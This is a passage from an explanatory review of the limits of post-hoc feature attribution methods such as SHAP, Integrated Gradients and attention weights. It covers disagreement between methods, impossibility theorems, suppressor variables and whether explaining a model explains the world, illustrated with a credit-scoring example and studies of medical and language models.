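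The third row concerns a user who doesn't suspect a tag and looks only at ordinary images. No map of an untagged X-ray can highlight a tag. The gradient and Integrated Gradients maps differ between the two networks, but a user normally has only one network and so can't compare them. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not heard about the cue did not reliably reject the faulty networks with any of the explanations.

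Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the feature attributions, but only if the user thought to test for them. Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a tag can also add the tag to some images and see whether the output changes, which is how the researchers found out which networks relied on it. Explanations would be more useful if they could reveal problems nobody had suspected.

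*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that explanations often do contain information about a network's reliance on a cue, but in a form that people can't easily see. This would account for the low similarities in the third row, and for the success of Lapuschkin and colleagues, who had a program look for patterns across many maps. If so, people may learn more from comparing many explanations than from studying the one for the case at hand.

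### When methods disagree

A lender, a doctor or a loan applicant usually has a single case to consider, and different methods may explain it differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed met such disagreements in their daily work. The interviewees cared about whether two explanations named the same top features, put them in the same order, and gave them the same signs. Krishna and colleagues measured these kinds of agreement between popular methods on tabular, text and image data, and found that the methods often disagreed. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, they mostly relied on ad hoc rules, such as preferring a method they already knew.

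The disagreement about the credit applicant is as large as it can be by the first of these measures, because the two marks that occlusion ranks highest are the two that Shapley values rank lowest. The two methods answer different questions. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues describe probably has the same cause, and users could avoid it by first deciding which question they want answered. But that would not help them choose between two methods meant to answer the same question.

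Some researchers treat agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is right. A long dispute over attention weights in language networks shows the difficulty with this. Many of these networks assign attention weights to the words they read, and people had presented the highest-weighted words as explanations. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected that attention weights did not correlate consistently with gradients or with the effect of leaving out each word. In one of their examples, a network reads that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden and has to answer where Sandra is. Its attention is on the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. When Jain and Wallace moved the attention to the sentence about John, the output stayed almost the same. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews their work and the replies to it.

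Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that adjusting the attention weights separately for each input does not produce a working model that attends to the wrong words. When they trained whole models to attend differently, the weights could not move as far from the originals as they had when adjusted input by input. In 2021, Neely and colleagues objected to the comparison with gradients, because a low correlation with another method counts against attention only if that method is nearly correct. They found little correlation between attribution methods in general.

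Schuster and Boge still think agreement is a good criterion, as it is in science when independent experiments give the same result. They add that all the methods might agree and be wrong, so each must first give consistent explanations when someone varies how it is applied. The comparison with experiments works only if the methods tend to make different errors, but several popular ones are variations on the gradient and may share its faults. Developers can also train a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced this way is no evidence that the explanations are correct.

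The freedom to choose among methods is more troubling when the person choosing has a stake in the result, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2022) argues. An engineer debugging a model wants the explanation to be right and can try several methods, but a company that has to justify a decision to a customer, a court or a regulator may want an explanation that protects it. The company picks the method, its settings and the baseline, and nobody can show that it picked wrongly because there is no agreed correct answer.

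The lender in the credit example could do this without calculating anything incorrectly. If it feared complaints about how it treats high utilization, it could use Shapley values with the original reference applicant and name delinquency and inquiries. To draw attention to high utilization instead, it could switch to a reference applicant who also has a short history. The denied applicant sees only the final notice. A company can even build a model so that post-hoc methods give misleading explanations of it.

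Bordt and colleagues add that giving an outside examiner access to the model would do little to make the explanations useful, because the examiner could then investigate the model directly. This seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates. Their argument is weaker where the law fixes the method and the baseline in advance, because the company then has fewer choices, but American credit rules do not fix both.

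### A test inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score patterns of activity inside a network instead of parts of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity in one layer as a combination of 32,768 features, few of which are active at once.

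They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these internal features whether a film review was positive. SHAP then scored how much each internal feature contributed to the probe's output. To find out what the internal features did in GPT-2 itself, the researchers raised them one at a time while the model processed a review, and recorded how its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word changed. They compared the SHAP scores with these effects for 116 internal features, using both a linear probe and a small neural network:

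| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP predicted only weakly which internal features mattered. It did not predict whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, since neither of its correlations with direction differs reliably from zero. The probe's own weights, which need no attribution method, predicted direction much better.

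The result for direction may be due more to averaging than to SHAP. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, each average equals the internal feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in those reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. Averaging would therefore erase the information about direction that the weights contain. SHAP scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, but they did only slightly better. Among the internal features that were active in a review, the average correlation between these scores and direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

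SHAP explained the probe, but the experiment changed GPT-2. For the linear probe the SHAP values are exact, so calculation errors can't account for the poor match. Madsen and colleagues, in their criticism of post-hoc tools, point out that a probe shows that some information can be read off a network, not that the network uses it. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison on purpose, since people who study a language model with probes want to learn about the language model. Their study is good evidence that an accurate explanation of a probe can be a poor explanation of the model behind it, but weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the function it is given.

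The study also shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct. For the neural probe, the scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. All three methods were explaining the same probe, so any difference between the probe and GPT-2 would have caused errors in all three sets of scores.

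In a last experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. In 100 cases they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only emotional word. They checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features whose activity had changed above those whose activity had not. It did so 79 per cent of the time for additions but only 52 per cent for deletions, where guessing would give 50. Yet the relative scores GPT-2 gave the two words shifted in the expected direction in 77 of the 100 deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many internal features slightly, leaving each change too small to detect. If so, failing to find a responsible feature after deleting a word does not show that the word had no effect.

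## What can be proved about the limits of attribution?

Some limits apply to whole families of attribution methods, whereas a test that one method fails might still be passed by a better one. The credit example shows such a limit. Compared with an applicant who has none of the four marks, the denied applicant gets Shapley values of 2 for short history, 2 for high utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If the lender had instead used the variant that adds 4 points for a short history, high utilization or both, the score would still be 9.5 and the Shapley values would be the same. But paying down the debt would lower the score to 5.5 and secure the loan under the original formula, while it would change nothing under the variant. An applicant who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether paying down the debt would help.

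Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general theorem about this kind of failure, for features that can change by small amounts.

### The theorem

A user sees the feature scores for one input and has to say whether the output would rise or fall if a certain feature increased a little. The user follows some rule, such as "a positive score means that the output would rise". The rule may involve chance. Two numbers describe how good it is:

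- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule answers "rise", over all the models whose output would rise.
- Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule answers "fall", over all the models whose output would fall.

Here, sensitivity and specificity describe a rule's worst case across models, whereas in medicine they describe a test's average performance across patients. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under two conditions no rule based on the scores can have a higher total. So if a rule is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every model whose output would rise, it is wrong at least 90 per cent of the time for some model whose output would fall.

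One condition is that the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are. Another is that the class of possible models includes models that behave the same way near the input but differently far from it, which neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the input at least some of the time.

The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores of an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Some papers misreport this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

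### One score, two slopes

A model with one feature can show the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the input be x = 1, and let the baseline be √0.6 or −√0.6 with equal probability. The model's output is 0 at the input and averages 0.6 over the two baselines, because x² is 0.6 for both and the x terms cancel. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Yet the slope of f at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so a small increase in the feature would raise the output.

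A negative score does not reliably indicate the opposite, either. The model g(x) = 0.6 − 0.6x also outputs 0 at x = 1 and has an average baseline output of 0.6, so its score is also −0.6, but its slope is −0.6. A user who knows the output, the baselines and the score cannot tell f from g. If the user's rule answers "rise" with probability p when the score is −0.6, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p.

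The proof constructs such a pair for any rule. It starts with one model whose output rises near the input and another whose output falls there. It then adds a constant c to the first model's output in a region that is away from the input and contains the baseline with probability q. This changes nothing near the input, but it raises the average baseline output by cq and so lowers the score by cq. With the right c, positive or negative, both models get the same score. The rule must then treat them alike, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

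With several features, one can do this for each feature in turn by adding a function of that feature alone that is zero near its current value. By linearity, the added function's scores add to the old scores, and only that feature's score changes. This proof does not cover conditional SHAP, which can also assign part of the change to correlated features.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using two tasks. In one, a user seeking recourse had to infer which way to move a feature. In the other, the user had to infer whether the model responded to a feature that might be spurious. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input could do better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

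These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people would actually train. It does not explain every failure, since it does not apply to methods that are not complete, such as the gradient. The gradient may have difficulty because it is exact only at the input itself, while the tasks concern a neighbourhood around it.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer the local question without feature scores. For f(x) = x² − x, two runs give outputs of 0 at x = 1 and 0.0101 at x = 1.01, so this increase raises the output. Computing SHAP values also requires running the model, usually many more times, so the direct approach needs no extra access.

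Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs, and the number depends on the accuracy and confidence the user wants. Suppose someone wants to know what share of small random changes to an input would raise the output. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, implies that 18,500 runs are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, for any model, regardless of the number of features.

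The user first has to state a precise question, including how large a change counts as small. The estimate may also miss a rare exception. A loan applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, but the lender can run it with lower credit utilization and tell the applicant the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

### How much does the worst case matter?

Real models may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. In a weighted sum, for example, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is its weight wᵢ times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A user who knows that the model is a weighted sum can divide the score by that difference, if it isn't zero, to get the weight and therefore the exact effect of any change to that feature. The same score can be useless or completely informative, depending on what the user already knows about the model.

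Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, develop this idea into a general theory. They start with all the functions the user considers possible that give the known output for the input. An explanation rules out some of them. They call it informative if, on some random sample of other inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer sets of predictions than before. The results depend on how complex the possible functions are:

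| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is bounded and cannot change too fast |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
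| Closest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient can be uninformative because adding tiny ripples to a linear function can change its gradient at a given point to almost anything while hardly affecting its outputs. The gradient then no longer indicates what the function does elsewhere. SHAP draws on more distant inputs, but a deep tree can have a tiny branch for a single value of a feature, and the scores then reflect what the tree does in that branch. Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative cases in the table stay uninformative for any finite number of explanations.

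Their standard is strict in requiring an explanation to rule out some behaviour with certainty. They leave the question of what an explanation makes probable to later work. They also assume that inputs vary continuously, so a random sample will almost never include the exact input named in a counterfactual. But the credit model has only 16 possible files, and a counterfactual settles the decision for one of them, which is informative even if the model could be any function. An applicant who only wants to know whether a particular change would work needs no other information.

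The closest counterfactual does better because no input nearer to the original has a different result. But the usual search methods are not guaranteed to find it.

Günther and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can be good enough for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For legal or safety-critical uses, they recommend adding information about how complex or stable the model is, which a list of scores alone does not provide.

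Some evidence suggests that scores for individual inputs carry information about real models. In a further test on GPT-2 Small, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off internal features in 100 sentences. SHAP scores for the individual sentences predicted the direction of the effects better than averaged scores did, even among active features only. This is a modest achievement, because the averaged scores had almost no information about direction. The individual scores were no better at ranking how much the active features mattered.

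### A correct answer to another question

Defenders of attribution can also reply that −0.6 is the correct difference between the model's output and its average output over the baselines, and was never meant to be a slope. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining a prediction relative to a background distribution from explaining the change from one input to another. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices.

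This is right about what the score means, but it implies that the score doesn't answer the local question. Better reporting would not fix that, because f and g have the same score even when the user knows the baselines. People do read scores as if they answered the local question. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a patient's SHAP values to predict what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

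Changing to another complete and linear method would not help either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to make methods produce similar attributions. A better baseline can help. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers a user who would ideally compare the input with its true counterfactual. If the model's gradient is bounded and changes slowly enough, a baseline closer to that counterfactual gives Integrated Gradients a smaller maximum error. In the one-feature example, a baseline of 0.99 gives a score of 0.0099, which has the right sign, but this score is just f(1) − f(0.99), which takes only two runs of the model to compute.

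Attributions can come with a guarantee if the procedure suits the question. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that the common practice of dropping features whose SHAP values have a small average size is unsafe. A feature can score zero on every realistic input and still affect the output, because the marginal approach to computing SHAP values also runs the model on unrealistic inputs, and the model's behaviour there can hide the effect. If the scores are instead averaged over all combinations of the features' values, including unrealistic ones, a small average does justify dropping the feature.

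### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result for strongly correlated features. Suppose a lender trains a model several times on the same data with different random seeds. Some versions may rely mostly on income and others on the ratio of debt to income, with nearly the same accuracy. A single ranking for all versions, with no ties allowed, has to place one of these features above the other, so it is wrong about the versions that rely more on the lower-ranked one. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and they report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

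The theorem is true, but it does not clearly show a defect in attribution, because faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models rely on different features. The applicant wants to know about the version the lender used, and a ranking can be correct for that version. The instability matters more to someone who treats the ranking as a finding about borrowers in general, or who audits a lender's training procedure. For these purposes, Caraker and colleagues average the SHAP values of at least 25 models and report ties, though the average may not describe any single model correctly.

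### Logic and Shapley values

Other critics start from logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a similarly minimal set of features that can change the decision if their values change. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

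The credit denial has two abductive explanations. Short history, high utilization and delinquency together guarantee a score of at least 7, and short history, high utilization and inquiries guarantee at least 6.5. Both are above the threshold of 6. The contrastive explanations are short history alone, high utilization alone, and delinquency together with inquiries. All four marks are therefore relevant. (Relevance here concerns the model. A suppressor variable can be relevant to a prediction although it is unrelated to the target, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give such variables nonzero scores.)

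Marques-Silva and Huang object that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They first made this case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can happen in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a very small example with a numerical output, in which all four inputs are equally likely:

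| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, and 1.25 if only x₂ is known. Learning x₁ raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers the average by 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

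The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional approaches to filling in missing features give the same Shapley values here. But changing the outputs in the first two rows, where x₁ is 0, can change those values without affecting what guarantees the output for (1, 1). The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues works in a similar way, by changing the model outside the region the user is asking about.

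Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what they are for. They correctly divide the difference between 1 and 0.75, and the function does use x₂ when x₁ is 0. But they mislead anyone who takes a score of 0 to mean that x₁ had nothing to do with the output.

Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the game, not to Shapley's formula. They propose a new game in which a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the small example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the credit denial, short history and high utilization get 5/12 each, and delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each. This reverses the order given by the usual Shapley values. The new order fits the fact that removing either short history or high utilization is enough to secure the loan.

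They built this into a tool called nuSHAP, which *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, July 2026) still advocates. In their experiments on tabular data and handwritten digits, nuSHAP's rankings had essentially no correlation with SHAP's. This shows how much the choice of game affects the rankings, but not which ranking is right, because the two tools measure different things.

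The new game also has drawbacks. It gives a value of zero to a set of features that leads to denial in 99 per cent of cases, because the set does not guarantee denial. And to keep the calculation fast, nuSHAP checks for a guarantee only on a sample of inputs. A set that guarantees the output throughout the sample may not guarantee it for other inputs, so nuSHAP can still be wrong about which features are relevant to the model.

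## Does explaining a model explain the world it was trained on?

Some people explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease or the habits of borrowers. In the pneumonia records, asthma was associated with survival, although it does not protect patients. A model can also rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the outcome.

### A useful feature that carries no information about the target

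Stefan Haufe and colleagues give a small example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The task is to predict an unobserved target, Y, from two measured features. One feature, X₂, is a nuisance that varies independently of Y. The other is a mixture of the two, X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the features, f = X₁ + X₂, which cancels the nuisance and gives Y exactly.

Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all assign −2 to X₁ and 3 to X₂. X₂ gets the larger score, even though X₂ alone provides no information about Y. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

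Conditional Shapley values can also give a suppressor all the credit. Suppose Y and the suppressor, X₂, are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. The expected output is −1 given only that X₁ is −2, 0 given only X₂, and 1 given both. Learning X₂ therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 1. Learning X₁ lowers the expected output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.

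Does the model use X₂? The answer depends on what kind of change one has in mind:

| Situation | X₁ | X₂ | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody edits the entry for X₂ | −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The nuisance itself rises | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Editing the entry alone changes the output. When the nuisance itself changes, X₁ changes too and the output stays the same. The notion of a model "using" a feature is clear enough once one specifies the change, though Haufe and colleagues think such examples cast doubt on it. The scores of −2 and 3 correctly describe the effect of editing one entry. An engineer who worries that the sensor for X₂ might fail needs that information, but it could mislead a scientist studying Y.

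Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a more realistic example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although the doctor had said not to. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. What people ate that morning has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes. But a reading of 125 is typical both of a diabetic patient who ate no carbohydrate and of a healthy patient with a C of 100. A good model therefore estimates a lower risk when C is high, and Shapley values show carbohydrate counting against diabetes. Someone who read this as a medical finding would conclude that a large breakfast protects people from diabetes.

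### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a requirement that would rule out such scores. Researchers now call it the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a nonzero score always implies an association with the target:

score of Xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

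When researchers estimate the scores from data, "nonzero" means significantly different from zero. The property is a minimum requirement, since even a method that scored every feature as zero would have it.

Haufe and colleagues list popular methods that lack the property, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, counterfactual explanations, and both the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP. The list also includes permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become.

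In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many of these methods. In their problem, only X₁ carries information about the target, and the noise in X₁ and X₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model's weight on X₂ is −c × s₁/s₂ times its weight on X₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times as large as s₂, the weight on X₂, the suppressor, is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the weight on X₁. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

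The methods that scored the suppressor zero all used the statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with X₁ + X₂, the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so X₂ gets zero.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared explanation methods on artificial images of 64 pixels. They put the signal that distinguished the two classes in the upper and lower left corners, and a nuisance pattern in the upper left and upper right corners. Linear classifiers learned to separate the classes almost perfectly when the signal was strong. The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked the pixels with signal above the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while a method called Pattern came close to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave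 the upper right corner, which contained no signal, more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal and background noise.

LIME may still have described the classifiers correctly, because they did use the nuisance pixels. The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so it penalizes a faithful explanation of any model that uses suppressors. Two of the most successful methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. They may have scored well because they mainly describe the data, which is not what someone asking about one prediction wants to know.

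### Why faithfulness tests and simple models do not help

Tests that remove features cannot detect suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse. In the first example, setting X₂ to 0 changes the output from the correct value, 1, to −2. Retraining without X₂ also reduces accuracy, because a model that has only X₁ cannot cancel the nuisance. The high score for X₂ therefore passes these tests, and it is faithful as a description of the model.

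Inherently interpretable models have the same limitation. The model X₁ + X₂ is very easy to read, but its equal weights do not show that one feature carries information about Y and the other only cancels noise. If the two features were independent, the same weights would mean that each contributed information of its own. A model with fewer features is easier to investigate, but it may still include a suppressor. People therefore need to know how the features are related in the data before they can say what the weights mean.

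This complicates audits. Suppose a blood marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model would use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A high score for sex could look like evidence that the model treats one sex as more prone to the disease. *Feature salience* (2026) warns of the same confusion in images, where attribution methods alone cannot show whether a model uses a watermark as a shortcut, which is a serious fault, or only to cancel unwanted variation, which may be harmless.

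The difference between explaining a model and explaining the world also matters to people who want to change an outcome. A credit applicant can lower the model's risk score by paying down debt, but that doesn't show that they are less likely to default. Similarly, treating a symptom may change a diagnostic model's output without curing the disease. An applicant who only wants the loan can ignore this difference, but a lender who wants to help customers avoid default needs to know whether paying down debt makes default less likely.

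### Is association the right requirement?

Haufe and colleagues argue that the property is necessary for all the common purposes they discuss, including checking a model's quality, scientific discovery and finding what to change. That claim seems too strong for checking models. They mention developers who want to find every feature a model uses so that they can remove the rest, and those developers need to know about suppressors.

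The requirement also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and Y is their product. Neither feature is associated with Y on its own, so both would have to get zero importance, even though together they determine Y. A geneticist who searched for the causes of a disease this way could miss two genes that cause it only in combination.

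Martin and Haufe concede that testing features one at a time is not enough. Their method, cc-Shapley, instead treats the other features as values set by an experimenter rather than observed by a doctor. A glucose level set this way gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero credit when it is added to a known glucose level. Both features still get credit in the example with the product.

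The resulting scores describe diabetes and no longer describe the model, which still uses the carbohydrate entry. Calculating them also requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes affect glucose, not the reverse. Data alone generally cannot establish this, so neither can a model fitted to the data.

### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and explanations would not be enough to justify claims about a phenomenon's structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization. Scientists who want to learn about a phenomenon from a model usually check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares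 how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so passing both cannot justify a claim about the phenomenon's structure.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and predicted well on held-out images. Heat maps highlighted both signs of disease and the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. A further test confirmed that the networks relied on the markers, since swapping them between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps showed what the networks relied on, but people needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to see that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

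A misleading feature might instead predict the label in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for an X-ray could be such a feature. A model that responds to positioning and a model that responds to disease would then make the same predictions on all available images, and collecting more images of the same kind would not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would show which feature a model uses. But nobody would know to create that image, or to look for a hospital that positions all patients alike, unless they already suspected positioning.

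A model can give the right answer for every possible input, use no misleading features, and still work differently from the phenomenon it predicts, because different steps can compute the same function. Suppose only one of two such models works as the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happens to have the matching model will form a true belief about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks.

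The suppressor example supports this conclusion without relying on internal steps. If Y and X₂ can take any value, X₁ + X₂ is correct in every case that could arise, and the formula perfectly explains the model. A scientist might still infer that raising X₂ would raise Y, but it would only lower X₁. This is the flagpole problem again, because Y helps determine X₁ and not the other way round.

The argument is weaker when scientists already know that the inputs determine the outcome. For example, a molecule's structure determines whether it kills a given bacterium under fixed conditions. A chemist could therefore use a model that was right about every molecule to predict the effect of replacing one part with another, though not to learn how the molecule kills. But scientists did not learn from the model that structure determines the effect. Oh and Jin respond similarly to proposals to build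 causal assumptions into a model. A faithful explanation of such a model may well describe the phenomenon, but only because somebody built those assumptions in.

### Evidence that links a model to its target

The missing evidence can come from elsewhere in science. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that such evidence matters more than whether people can see inside the model. It begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule allows much more mixing.

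People can learn from this without following the individual moves. The model offers what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies mild preferences as a possible cause of segregation. A how-actually explanation of segregation in real cities would also require evidence that such preferences drive people's decisions to move. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target.

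She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the target |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Extensive, because doctors already know how the appearance of moles relates to cancer |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Partial, because the network may respond to doctors' decisions to order tests |
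| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Very weak for the developers' theory about hormones before birth, because the network responded to grooming and conventions for profile pictures |

Sullivan thinks people can learn a lot about skin cancer from the first network and almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the third. The networks are equally opaque, so she concludes that the difference comes from the link.

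The comparison is persuasive, but opacity and link uncertainty are harder to separate than it suggests. Doctors' knowledge of moles supports the first network only if the network responds to the moles and not, for example, to a ruler placed beside suspicious ones. Sullivan accepts that people need to know roughly what a network responds to, and she recommends heat maps for ruling out irrelevant cues such as a snowy background. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, however, heat maps did not reliably reveal cues that nobody had suspected.

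Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan exaggerates how much these models explain. Jensen considers them phenomenological models, which capture real regularities but leave open the causal mechanisms behind them. On this view, scientists have a link between the model and the world but don't know the mechanism. This fits the suppressor example well, because X₁ + X₂ clearly predicts Y even if we don't know why. The practical difference between the two views may be small, since Sullivan wants evidence that the causes or dependencies in the model also operate in the target, and scientists would often need the same experiments to investigate the mechanism.

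### Explanations as hypotheses

Explanations may still help scientists decide which experiments to do. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a post-hoc explanation can contribute to science even if it is only approximately true of the model, as long as scientists treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them. Oh and Jin's later argument allows this use if support for the hypothesis comes from outside the model.

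Oh's main example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the networks' predictions led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. This is a finding about tissue, and other researchers could check it without using the networks. But Oh describes no test on new patients, and a pattern that researchers discover and test in the same samples is more likely to be a coincidence. The finding also doesn't show whether the fat cells affect the islets.

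Felix Wong and colleagues (2024) included a stronger test in their study of antibiotics. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. They then used graph neural networks, which represent a molecule by its atoms and the bonds between them, to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds. To explain the predictions, they ran a search for substructures (parts of molecules) that the networks associated with antibiotic activity. Each substructure gave chemists a hypothesis they could test in the laboratory, that compounds containing it would kill bacteria.

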